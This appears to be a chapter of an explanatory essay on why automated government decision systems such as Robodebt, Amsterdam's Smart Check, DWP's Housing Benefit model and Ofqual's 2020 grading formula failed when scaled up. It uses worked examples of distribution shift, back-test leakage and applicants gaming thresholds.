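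Tribunals repeatedly ruled against debts based on averaging while the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The inquiry later heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts from averaging alone, and the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful.

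In 2021 a Federal Court judge approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, of which it had collected about A$751 million. The government refunded what it had collected and paid a further A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Even before that second settlement, the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later reported on the conduct of six people the inquiry had referred to it.

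### Bad management or automation?

HMRC's scheme matched data and Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, so neither used machine learning. HMRC also told the auditors that it had not automated any decision, since a member of staff suspended each payment. One could reasonably blame both failures on bad management and conclude that they are weak evidence about AI. Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, took roughly this view of HMRC, praising the pilot as innovative but calling the first rollout poorly managed, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. HMRC's internal auditors also blamed weak oversight.

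This is right about the immediate cause. A better matching rule would not have restored the payroll check at the start, and no improvement to the Robodebt software would have made averaging lawful. But governments often make bad decisions about procedure, and most do not affect tens of thousands of families within three months.

HMRC's rollout opened about 2,000 enquiries in its first seven weeks and more than 21,000 in the next six. Parents had a month to reply, so HMRC sent most of its letters before it could learn much from the answers to the first large batches. It recognised the problem around the middle of October, and in the two weeks from 13 October it opened almost 10,000 more enquiries. Staff handled each one, but they could work that fast only because the matching had already supplied 40,537 names and nobody had to look at payroll records first.

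Automation may also make this kind of management failure more likely. Software finds suspicious cases quickly, but checking each one properly takes almost as much work as before. As the number of cases grows, skilled checking becomes the bottleneck, so it is an obvious thing to cut. HMRC postponed its check because it lacked people who could do it, and Robodebt passed the work to benefit recipients. Two cases do not prove a general rule, but any department that expands an automated search faster than it can train investigators will feel the same pressure to cut checks.

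Automation explains only part of these failures. Kenya's education ministry failed to reproduce a successful programme, though no software was involved, and a government can send a badly designed paper form to every household in the country. HMRC began correcting its mistakes within weeks. Robodebt was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, but the government continued it for almost three more years. Automation helps to explain how the scheme reached so many people so quickly, but not why ministers and officials kept it running.

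## When the population differs from the data

HMRC and the Australian government both made the mistake of changing their systems on the way to national scale. A department that keeps the same software, letters and order of checks, and trains enough staff to read every file as carefully as before, can still get worse results because the system is now used on different people. An official who relies on premise 3 assumes that the national population is like the pilot's.

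Engineers call it distribution shift when the cases a system handles in use differ from the cases they built or tested it on. There are several kinds, and a department that mistakes one for another is likely to choose the wrong fix.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

*X* stands for all the information the system has about a claim, such as the claimant's age, savings and type of job, and *Y* for whether the claim is incorrect. P(*X*) is how common each kind of claim is, and P(*Y*) is the base rate of incorrect claims. A risk score is an estimate of P(*Y* | *X*), the probability that a claim is incorrect given *X*.

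In covariate shift, P(*X*) changes and P(*Y* | *X*) stays the same. Suppose a department builds a model in a city where nearly every claimant has a steady wage, then extends it to a coastal region with many seasonal hotel workers. Seasonal workers misreport their income at the same rate in both places, but the city had so few of them that the model learned little about them.

In label shift, P(*Y*) changes and P(*X* | *Y*) stays the same. Incorrect claims look the same as before, and so do correct ones, but the proportion of each changes. This can happen if engineers train a model on claims that caseworkers had already flagged as suspicious, half of them incorrect, and the department then runs it on every new claim.

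In concept shift, P(*Y* | *X*) changes. If parliament raises the savings limit for a benefit from £6,000 to £16,000, a claim from someone with £10,000 in savings goes from incorrect to correct, although her record is the same. Concept shift can also occur between places. In HMRC's travel data, a missing return flight was much weaker evidence of emigration in Northern Ireland than elsewhere in the UK.

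Analysts can spot covariate shift in the incoming claims before anyone knows which are incorrect. They can correct for pure label shift with arithmetic once they have a good estimate of the new base rate. Concept shift is harder to catch, because the records can look normal and only new investigations reveal that claims with the same score are now incorrect at a different rate. Real populations usually shift in more than one way at once.

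### Why precision falls

Label shift does its damage through precision. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged claim is incorrect is

P(*Y* | flag) = P(flag | *Y*) × P(*Y*) / P(flag),

which is the earlier formula for precision in different notation. Suppose a system flags 70% of incorrect claims and 30% of correct ones. If 500 of 1,000 claims are incorrect, it flags 350 of those and 150 of the rest, so its precision is 70%. If only 70 of 1,000 are incorrect, it flags 49 of those and 279 of the rest, and its precision is about 15%.

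The system distinguishes correct from incorrect claims equally well in both cases. To restore 70% precision at the lower base rate while still catching 70% of the incorrect claims, engineers would have to cut the false positive rate from 30% to about 2.3%, which would take a far better model.

Precision can also fall without any shift if an agency works further down its list. Suppose a model ranks 100,000 claims by risk. If the ranking works, incorrect claims become less common towards the bottom.

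| Claims reviewed, from the top | Incorrect claims found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| 5,000 | 1,800 | 36% |
| 20,000 | 3,600 | 18% |

A pilot that reviews the riskiest 1% of claims in a few towns would get 60%. A rollout that reviews the riskiest 5% everywhere would get 36% with the same model and the same kind of people. The difference comes from the share of claims that staff review, not the number. A national programme that reviewed only the riskiest 1% would still get 60%, even with a hundred times as many cases.

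### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government built a machine-learning model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation. Under the old process, staff read each application and passed doubtful ones to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. With the model, the city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The fullest account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The journalists obtained the city's code and documents, and the city ran their tests on its real data and sent back totals.

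Smart Check's 15 features covered an applicant's address, housing, past benefits, assets and income, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of such systems. None recorded gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some features might stand in for them. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that staff can see what raised a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

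The city had trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "worth investigating". The old process had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The true base rate could have been higher or lower than 7%, because staff may have flagged people who had done nothing wrong and missed others who had, and the city admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement. But the base rate was almost certainly far below half. The training data also lacked outcomes for people whom staff had never investigated, a problem known as selective labels.

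A rough calculation shows how this could make a threshold far too low. Suppose the score was an accurate probability for a training set in which half the cases were worth investigating. Suppose also that the true share among new applicants was 7% and nothing else differed. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27. Multiplying by the new base-rate odds, 0.07/0.93, gives odds of about 0.096, or a probability of roughly 9%. The city would have been sending applicants to an investigator when their chance of meriting it was only about 9%. To flag only those who were more likely than not to merit investigation, it would have needed a threshold of about 0.93.

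Before the model affected anyone, the city ran it on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this was close to a shadow-mode test. The city also had to decide what counted as fair, and the available measures gave conflicting results. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model.

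| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last, the share of flags that were mistakes, which was higher for Dutch applicants.

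The city chose to equalise the false positive share because an investigation without cause harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It thought the measure in the last row focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The choice is reasonable, but its weakness for scaling is that the false positive share changes with the base rate. That share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group not worth investigating, or *f* × (1 − *b*).

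Suppose 60% of the test cases in one group and 40% in another are worth investigating, and a model's false positive rates for the two groups are 30% and 20% respectively. Both groups have a false positive share of 12%, so the model passes. If only 7% of each group's live applications are worth investigating, the shares become about 28% and 19%. The model is no longer fair by the city's measure, although the model itself has not changed.

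By that measure, the first version failed the shadow test. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The old process was also biased, but in a different way. Staff were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and seemed less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

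Engineers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others when the model learned from them. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people without one. Among cases not worth investigating, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and features associated with a non-Western nationality. The reweighting almost eliminated the gap in false positive share between the two groups, but it widened the gap in false positive rate between full-time parents and other people.

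In the Algorithm Register, the city described Smart Check as better than an employee at judging which applications to investigate, and as more even-handed on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city began a live pilot, which ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports and from April to July according to the register. The model screened every incoming application, and an employee trained in the risk of over-trusting the model checked each application it flagged before any full investigation.

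In the pilot, the bias reversed. Applicants with Dutch nationality were more likely to be wrongly flagged than those without, and women were 22% more likely than men. The project was meant to reduce investigations, but the number rose, and they were hardly more likely to find anything than under the old process. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which fits the calculation above, and points out that the city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and nobody has established its cause. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones were labelled "worth investigating". If the city had equalised the groups on data like that and the base rate had then fallen to the same low level for both, non-Dutch applicants would have fared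 worse, but Dutch applicants did. Perhaps the reweighting overcorrected for the people who applied in 2023, or the mix of applicants had changed. Some of the reversal may be chance, since the subgroups in three months of applications from one city are small.

This pilot succeeded as a test. The city had already tried the model without consequences for applicants, found a bias, corrected it and checked the correction, but it learned only from live use that the result did not hold. It learned this in about three months, in one city, and stopped. The applicants it investigated needlessly in that time were still harmed.

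Because Smart Check fully replaced the old process during the pilot, the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. It could compare the pilot's results with earlier results from its staff, but any change in who was applying would affect that comparison.

People involved disagreed about whether a better model would have been acceptable. According to an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, de Koning, who worked on the project, saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer welfare system, while de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, saw a risk to recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could remove. A pilot can show whether the threshold was too low, but it can't resolve this disagreement.

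### Britain's Housing Benefit model

Smart Check never got past its pilot. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which is responsible for most British benefits, did extend a risk model for Housing Benefit to councils across the country. Councils administer this benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent. The model scores every claim by the probability that the claimant's circumstances have changed, and councils review the highest-scoring claims.

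In 2019, 16 councils tried this on high-risk and medium-risk claims. The reviews changed the entitlement in 64% of the high-risk cases and 22% of the medium-risk ones, according to *A9/2020* (2020), a circular to councils from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). DWP took this as proof that the model predicted well and paid councils to use it more widely. It originally planned for councils to review the 400,000 highest-scoring claims each year (*A5/2020*, 2020). The pandemic interrupted this plan, and DWP relaunched the scheme in October 2020 with up to 200,000 reviews over six months.

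The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that 37% of reviews found a wrong payment in 2020–21, 34% in 2021–22 and 37% in 2022–23. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group behind the freedom of information request, describes this in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) as a fall from two in three to one in three. DWP told the newspaper that it could not comment before the general election, so there is no official explanation of the drop.

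According to The Guardian, the tool does not use AI or machine learning. DWP says it uses logistic and linear equations that take in a claimant's age, gender, savings, tenancy, household and other characteristics. Analysts normally fit such equations to past cases, so the tool differs little from simple machine learning, and distribution shift can affect it in the same way.

A claim was "wrongly flagged" if its review changed nothing. The pilot's 64% counts any change in entitlement, including increases, and most changes of circumstances involve no fraud. The Guardian puts the cost of reviews that changed nothing at about £4.4 million. At the £21.43 that DWP paid councils for each review, that comes to about 205,000 reviews, so the figure covers officials' work but not claimants' time or worry. The scheme still saved £2.71 for every pound spent on reviews in 2021–22.

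#### What might explain the drop

The rate fell immediately and then stayed between 34% and 37% for three years. A difference that existed from the first day of the rollout fits this pattern better than causes that build up slowly, which fit poorly unless something else offset them. Several such differences could explain the drop, but none has been proven to.

Councils may have worked further down the ranking than in the pilot. DWP's circulars don't give the score at which a pilot case counted as high-risk. If the pilot's high-risk group was a smaller share of claims than the national top 400,000, the rollout would have included many claims that the pilot would have called medium-risk. At the pilot's rates, a mixture of 36% high-risk and 64% medium-risk claims would yield almost exactly 37%. That is suggestive, but The Guardian's figures imply only around 300,000 reviews in three years, far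 fewer than DWP first planned, so councils as a whole had little need to go far down the list.

The reviews also changed. In the original plan, each claimant had to supply all their details again. By the relaunch, a council could start from the details it already held and seek new evidence from the claimant where possible. Reviews done this way may find fewer changes and lead to fewer claims being closed because the claimant did not reply. The Department for Work and Pensions lets councils count such closures as successful reviews, according to *Appendix A*, its list of answers to councils' questions. Most pilot councils had used postal forms, which people can easily fail to return. If the pilot counted those closures in the same way, part of its 64% was non-response rather than error, much as in HMRC's pilot.

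It is also uncertain whether councils received the same model as in the pilot. DWP withdrew its old risk data in January 2020 while it developed and tested a new method, and the circulars do not specify how close the pilot's version was to the final one. The councils certainly differed from those in the pilot. Participation was voluntary, and two later DWP circulars, *A6/2021* (2021) and *A5/2022* (2022), record that 266 councils joined in the first year and 239 in the second. Any of these differences would be a failure of premise 1 or 2, not premise 3.

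The population had shifted as well. *Appendix A*, a separate list of answers from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) about how it measures councils' performance, explains that fewer claimants had a change of circumstances during the pandemic because fewer gained hours or income from self-employment. That would be concept shift, since a claim with the same characteristics had become less likely to be wrong. However, DWP was explaining a fall in councils' performance scores, not in the success rate of reviews, and that rate was no better in 2022–23, after the restrictions had ended. There was also covariate shift, because new working-age claims had largely moved to another benefit, Universal Credit, and the caseload fell by 11.8% between August 2019 and August 2020. But a shift that size seems too small to halve the success rate by itself.

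One weakness in the model probably kept the rate low. The model predicted changes of every kind, while reviews are meant to find changes that nobody has reported. People in supported accommodation, such as hostels with care staff, received high scores because their awards are large and two to three times as likely to end. But a council that already hears promptly when a hostel resident moves out gains little from reviewing the claim. The scores also ignored recent reviews, so a claim checked last month could appear near the top of the list again. DWP told councils to use their judgement and move on to the next claim. If the pilot used the same model, it had the same weakness, so the weakness probably did not cause the drop.

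DWP could have cheaply told many of these explanations apart by having councils review a few hundred claims each year under the pilot's rules. Because it did not, nobody can say how much of the fall came from the population.

In *LA Welfare Direct 2/2026* (2026), DWP prepared councils for a seventh year of reviews. It has moved towards choosing whole categories of claim. In 2025–26 it asked for reviews of all pension-age claimants who do not receive Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners, according to Lewes and Eastbourne Councils' *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*. According to Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, the 2026–27 reviews cover only pension-age claims, and the council suspends the claim of anyone who does not complete the review within a month.

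DWP's forecasts have been closer for a newer programme, Targeted Case Review, in which staff check existing Universal Credit claims. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), staff found that 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, against an expected 24%. The programme still saved an estimated £581 million over three years, 11% more than DWP had expected. Savings can exceed the forecast despite a lower error rate if the errors are larger or staff review more claims than expected.

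### Predicting harm to children

In child welfare the base rate is often much lower than in benefits, and a score that is too high or too low can do more damage. Rapid Safety Feedback began in Hillsborough County, Florida, after nine children were killed there between 2009 and 2012. Eckerd, the non-profit that took over the county's child welfare services, studied those cases and developed a tool with the software company Mindshare to pick out open cases that resembled them. Experienced staff then reviewed each selected case with the caseworker. Eckerd reported no further deaths of that kind among the children it served, and other states took an interest.

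That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Nine deaths over several years in one county is a small number, and a county that adopts a programme just after a cluster of deaths will usually see fewer deaths afterwards, even if the programme has no effect. The new reviews might also have protected children without the software.

Illinois bought the tool and dropped it in 2017. That December, the Chicago Tribune reported that the tool had given more than 4,100 children in the state a 90% or greater probability of death or serious injury, including 369 at 100%. If those probabilities had been accurate, at least 3,690 of the children would have died or suffered serious harm. Some children died even though the tool had not rated them as high risk. Beverly Walker, the director of the state's child welfare agency, said it was not predicting the bad cases.

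Nobody has established that the model failed in Illinois because it was made for Florida's families. The Tribune also found errors in how Illinois's records linked investigations of siblings, so bad data may have distorted scores that would otherwise have been sensible. And a score of 100% for hundreds of children would have been absurd in Florida too. If the average child's risk of death is one in 10,000, even a tool that selects children at fifty times that risk will be wrong about nearly all of them.

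In England, researchers found the problem before any council had used their models on a family. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, spent 18 months building and testing models with four local authorities. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) describes a back-test in which the models predicted eight outcomes at points where a social worker had to decide whether to intervene and how strongly. The researchers then checked later records to see whether each case had escalated.

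The team set its pass mark in advance, at an average precision of 65%. Average precision combines a model's precision at every threshold officials might use to flag cases, so a model can't pass by doing well at just one. The team built four models for each of the eight outcomes, some with information from social workers' written reports and some without, and all 32 failed. None could accurately predict whether the risks to a child would escalate, according to Knowledge Hub's *What Works for Children's Social Care (WWCSC) report* (2020).

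On average, six in ten of the children the models flagged were not at risk of the outcome, and the models missed four in five of those who were. If 100 children's cases were going to escalate, a model with those error rates would flag 20 of them and miss 80. It would also flag 30 children whose cases would not escalate. A social worker who took the absence of a flag as reassurance might look less closely at the 80 children the model missed.

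Distribution shift does not explain these results, because each authority's models were trained on its own past cases. The models performed too poorly even there, and would probably have done worse in a pilot somewhere new. The test also used methods from 2020. Current language models can read a social worker's notes far better, so a new test might give different results.

Michael Sanders, a co-author of the study, called on anyone who believes that predictive models work to publish their evidence openly, in Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. A council thinking of buying such a model would need evidence from its own recent cases, because a model that did well in another county may have been tested where the outcome was more or less common, or where staff recorded it differently.

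## Testing on past results: England's 2020 exam grades

The second half of Premise 3 is that the system has the same information in use as it had in testing. A back-test can break this condition without anyone noticing. Suppose a benefits office tests a model on last year's claims. Caseworkers have since corrected many of the dates and incomes in those records, so the model gets cleaner data in the test than it will get from new claims. Engineers call this leakage. Shadow mode often exposes it, because live claims arrive uncorrected.

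In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. They included GCSEs, which pupils take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18 and which universities use to choose students. The exam regulator, Ofqual, had until August to produce grades by other means. A pilot could not have measured the accuracy of those grades, because no pupils were sitting exams whose results could be compared with them. Ofqual therefore relied on a back-test using 2019 results, without a pilot or shadow mode.

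### How the formula set a grade

The method was a fixed formula, not machine learning, although one part of it used a table of past results. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes it in full. For each subject, schools sent in the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual wanted the ranking because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades.

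For most A level students, the formula then did not use the teachers' grades. It started from the school's grades in the subject over the previous three years, and adjusted them if the 2020 students had better or worse GCSE results than their predecessors. The adjustment used a national table that divides students into ten bands by GCSE results and shows what share of each band achieved each A level grade. In Ofqual's example table, 36.1% of students in the top band achieved an A*, the highest grade, compared with 0.5% in the fifth band.

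For each grade *k*, the formula is

*P*ₖ = *c*ₖ + *r*(*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ).

*P*ₖ is the share of this year's class that should get grade *k* or better, and *c*ₖ is the share of the school's past students who did. The national table predicts the other two shares, *q*ₖ for this year's students and *p*ₖ for the past ones. The weight *r* is the proportion of students with GCSE results on record, among either this year's students or past students, whichever is lower. If nobody has GCSE results on record, *r* is 0 and the school gets its old results again.

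Ofqual's worked example is a class of 35 in which 31 students have GCSE records, so *r* is 31/35, or 0.89. At grade A, the calculation is 19.1 + 0.89 × (22.5 − 18.8), which gives 22.4%. (Two of these figures change slightly partway through Ofqual's own version, but the grades come out the same.)

| Grade or better | Past results (*c*) | Predicted, past students (*p*) | Predicted, this year (*q*) | Share to award (*P*) | Students out of 35 |
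|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 3 |
| A | 19.1% | 18.8% | 22.5% | 22.4% | 8 |
| B | 42.7% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 47.5% | 17 |
| C | 74.2% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 79.1% | 28 |
| D | 88.8% | 84.1% | 88.0% | 92.3% | 32 |
| E | 95.5% | 95.9% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 34 |

Students then receive grades in the order their teachers ranked them. The top three receive an A*, the next five an A, and so on down to the 35th, who fails even if the teacher expected that student to pass. Finally, exam boards moved the grade boundaries nationally to bring each subject's results close to a target.

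Small classes needed an exception, because a few past students say very little about the next ones. Ofqual measured size by combining the number of students this year, *n*, with the number in the past data, *m*, in a harmonic mean:

*H* = 1 / (0.5/*n* + 0.5/*m*).

If *H* was below 5, students received the grades their teachers gave them. If it was above 15, the formula applied in full. Between the two, Ofqual mixed the teachers' distribution with the formula's, giving the teachers' distribution a weight of (15 − *H*)/10. For a class of 6 in a school with 30 past students, *H* is 10, so each distribution counted for half.

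### The flaw in the back-test

Ofqual tested the formula by using only earlier years' results as the schools' past data to predict 2019 grades, then comparing the predictions with students' actual grades. But the formula also needed a ranking, and teachers had not ranked the 2019 students for this purpose, so Ofqual used the order of their actual exam marks.

Using the students' real order in the test gave the formula part of the answer it was meant to predict. If the formula had predicted every school's distribution perfectly, it would have scored 100%, however badly teachers rank their students. Ofqual described tied marks as the "only limitation" of using the real order, although it acknowledged elsewhere that its accuracy figures assumed correct rankings.

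The test was still useful for choosing a method. All three families of method that Ofqual compared relied on the ranking, so a perfect ranking made them all look more accurate. But the test could not give a realistic estimate of how many students would get the right grade in August. These are some of the results for the chosen formula.

| Subject | Students in the test | Grade exactly right | Right to within one grade |
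|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE mathematics | 719,874 | 73.5% | 99.2% |
| GCSE music | 34,049 | 39.3% | 82.5% |
| A level history | 47,044 | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| A level mathematics | 83,898 | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| A level French | 7,589 | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| A level Italian | 799 | 26.7% | 75.0% |

Ofqual emphasised in its summary that the formula was right to within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A level subjects, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries. That standard is easy to meet. If the grades in the table are correct, giving everybody in the class of 35 above a C would be right to within one grade for 24 students. The standard also allows errors of one grade, which can be enough for a student to lose a university place.

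With all schools included, the formula gave fewer than half the students exactly the right grade in 22 of the 55 subjects. Many of those subjects have small classes, where teachers' grades would have replaced the formula in practice. In mathematics, where few classes are that small, the formula gave 39% of students, or about 33,000 people, the wrong grade, even with a perfect ranking.

Ofqual pointed out that ordinary exam grades are unreliable too. It compared how often its model predicted the exact grade with the chance that normal marking gives the same grade as a senior examiner would, and found similar ranges. But this compared real marking with predictions made using the true order of the students.

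Gill, a researcher at the Cambridge University organisation that runs several exam boards, made a fairer comparison in *How reliable are component grades as predictors of qualification grades?* (2020) by giving a short exam the same advantage. He took pupils' answers to a 100-mark GCSE mathematics paper from 2019, removed questions at random, and regraded the pupils on what was left. He checked how often the new grades matched the pupils' grades for the whole qualification, then checked again after rearranging the new grades within each school to follow the pupils' true order, as Ofqual had done.

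When cut to 20 marks, the test gave 40.7% of pupils the right grade. After the rearrangement, that rose to 74.6%, just above the 73.5% for Ofqual's formula. Gill concluded that the formula appeared to be about as accurate as "a single 20-mark maths test". He found much the same for A level computing.

Using the true rank order therefore added 34 percentage points to the apparent accuracy of a very short test. Teachers who have taught a class for two years may well rank it better than 20 marks' worth of questions can, so Ofqual's figure can't be corrected by subtracting 34 points. Gill's test also had a small advantage because its questions counted towards the grade being predicted. His result shows that a perfect ranking can make weak evidence look strong, but it doesn't measure how accurate the 2020 grades were.

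Ofqual could have made its back-test more realistic by adding errors to the 2019 rankings, such as by swapping some neighbouring students, and reporting how quickly accuracy fell. It did something similar when it estimated how far the small-class exception would raise grades, moving 30% of the students at each grade up to the next one to imitate optimistic teachers.

### Right for the school, wrong for the student

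The formula predicts how many students in a class will get each grade. That prediction can be correct even when many students get the wrong grade. If the A/B boundary falls between the eighth and ninth students and a teacher ranks those two in the wrong order, the class of 35 still has five As and nine Bs, but both students get the wrong grade.

If the teacher had drawn the names from a hat, the class's distribution of grades would still be exactly right, but on average only about seven of the 35 students (21%) would get the grade they deserved. (That average number is the sum of the squares of the numbers of students at each grade, divided by 35.) An official who checked only whether each school's results looked plausible would not notice anything wrong.

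Other students could lose out even if their teachers ranked them perfectly. Suppose none of a school's last 60 students achieved an A* in a subject, and all of them were in the fifth GCSE band. In a new class of 20, 19 students are also in the fifth band and one is in the top band. According to the example table, that student has a 36.1% chance of an A*, which raises the predicted share of A* grades for the class by 1.8 percentage points. For 20 students, that is about a third of one A* grade, which rounds to zero.

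Denying any one such student the A* is more likely right than wrong. But if a thousand schools each had one, about 361 of those students would have earned an A* in the exam, and the formula would have given it to none of them before the national adjustment. Ofqual described the uncertainty in its results as unbiased, which may have been true of schools on average but was not true of the strongest students in schools with weak past results.

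### What happened in August

Students received their A level results on 13 August 2020. Of 718,276 grades, 39.1% were lower than the teacher's grade, 58.7% were the same and 2.2% were higher. Ofqual's process had lowered about 280,000 grades, most of them by a single grade. The share of grades at A or above still rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019.

Much of that rise came from the small-class exception. In German, where almost 70% of schools had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, the share of grades at A or above rose by 13.3 points. In mathematics, where 9% of schools did, it rose by 0.8 points. Across all subjects, the share rose by 4.7 points at private schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual attributed the differences between school types to the usual yearly variation, but class size probably explains some of them, since private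 schools tend to teach smaller groups.

Ofqual had expected the exception for small classes to raise results and had considered lowering everyone else's grades to compensate. It decided against this because it would have penalized students in large classes for the generous grades given in small ones. But its simulation underestimated how generous teachers would be. In the simulation, German results at A or above exceeded the national target by 5 points, whereas in 2020 they exceeded it by 15.8. This was the second time the test had used milder inputs than the real ones, although Ofqual had taken its 30% from the high end of earlier research.

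Later in August, Ofqual withdrew the policy and gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. GCSE students got their results the same way. In a later report, *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, Ofqual apologised for the distress and described how it had tried before results day to find students whom the formula might have treated unfairly.

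Ofqual looked for students near the top of their school's ranking whose GCSE results or teacher's grade set them apart from the rest, and whose calculated grade differed from the teacher's. The search based on GCSE results picked out 0.4% of entries, and the one based on teachers' grades 0.3%. Ofqual could not tell whether these calculated grades were wrong, because the cut-offs were largely arbitrary and staff often remained unsure after examining individual cases. It concluded that only an appeal after results day could settle such cases.

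The search was for unusual students, so the 0.4% is not an estimate of how many grades were wrong. An ordinary student whom a teacher had ranked one place too low, just below a grade boundary, would not have looked unusual.

### Would teachers' grades have been better?

Ofqual had good reasons not to accept the teachers' grades unadjusted. Those grades would have raised the share of A level grades at A* from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to about 65%, far more than results had ever risen in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. Some schools were more optimistic than others, so a student with a cautious teacher could have lost a university place to an equally able student with a generous one. Ministers had also instructed Ofqual to keep the national grade distribution close to that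 of earlier years.

Later research supports part of this argument. In *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) found that teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average than the previous years' results, and that the increase varied between subjects. But they found no substantial new bias linked to the student and school characteristics they could measure. Together, those characteristics explained less than 1% of the variation in grades at A level.

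Ofqual's other defence, that neither the teachers' grades nor the formula's can be checked against exams that were never held, is harder to answer. Ofqual wrote in its executive summary, about students who thought they would have done better in an exam, "We will never know." Critics who called the lowered grades wrong often treated the teacher's grade as the truth, though it was also a prediction. A better formula might have helped some students, but no formula could have shown how each student would have done in the exam.

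That is also a reason to make more modest claims about the back-test. Ofqual could have told students that if their teachers ranked everyone perfectly, the formula would give about 61% of them the right A level mathematics grade. It could have added that the real figure would be lower, and that Ofqual did not know by how much.

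## When people learn to game the system

Premise 4 is that a system does not change the behaviour of the people it assesses. This held in Ofqual's back-test because the students had sat their exams a year before anyone designed the formula, but people can react to a system in live use.

Gaming means changing what the system sees to get a better result, without changing what the system is meant to measure. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody would read. The paper uses the word only for conduct within the rules. Here it also covers fraud, because fraudsters weigh benefits against drawbacks in much the same way.

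### A threshold and the cost of reaching it

In one model of gaming, an agency publishes a rule for making decisions about people. Each person then changes the facts about themselves that the rule uses if the gain from a more favorable decision exceeds the cost of the change. The agency succeeds when its decision matches what the person deserved before changing anything. It should therefore choose the rule that will be most accurate after people react to it, which may not be the most accurate rule on past data.

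Suppose an agency pays a £200 grant to everyone with a need score of at least 50 out of 100. It has 1,000 applicants, ten at each score from 1 to 100, so 510 are entitled. Faking each extra point, perhaps by hiding a possession before a home visit, costs £20 in trouble and risk. An applicant with a true score of *x* must spend £20 × (50 − *x*) to reach the threshold. That is less than £200 if *x* is above 40, so the 90 applicants with scores from 41 to 49 all move up to 50. The agency pays 600 grants, 90 of them wrongly.

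Nobody now has a recorded score between 41 and 49, and 100 people have exactly 50, when only ten should. A score of 50 used to mean that the applicant was entitled, but the agency's own rule caused concept shift, and now only one in ten people with that score is entitled.

The agency could anticipate the gaming and raise the threshold to 59. An applicant with a true score of 49 would then have to spend £200 to gain £200, and wouldn't bother. Everyone from 50 to 58 would still exaggerate, so the right 510 people would get the grant. But 90 of them would have had to cheat to get what they were owed, spending £9,000 in total, and any who refused to cheat would lose the grant.

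| Threshold | Nobody games | Half of those who would gain do | Everyone who would gain does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | no errors | 45 wrongly paid | 90 wrongly paid |
| 59 | 90 wrongly refused | 45 wrongly refused | no errors |

A pilot would probably resemble the first column. A threshold of 50 would produce no mistakes, and officials would reject 59 as needlessly harsh.

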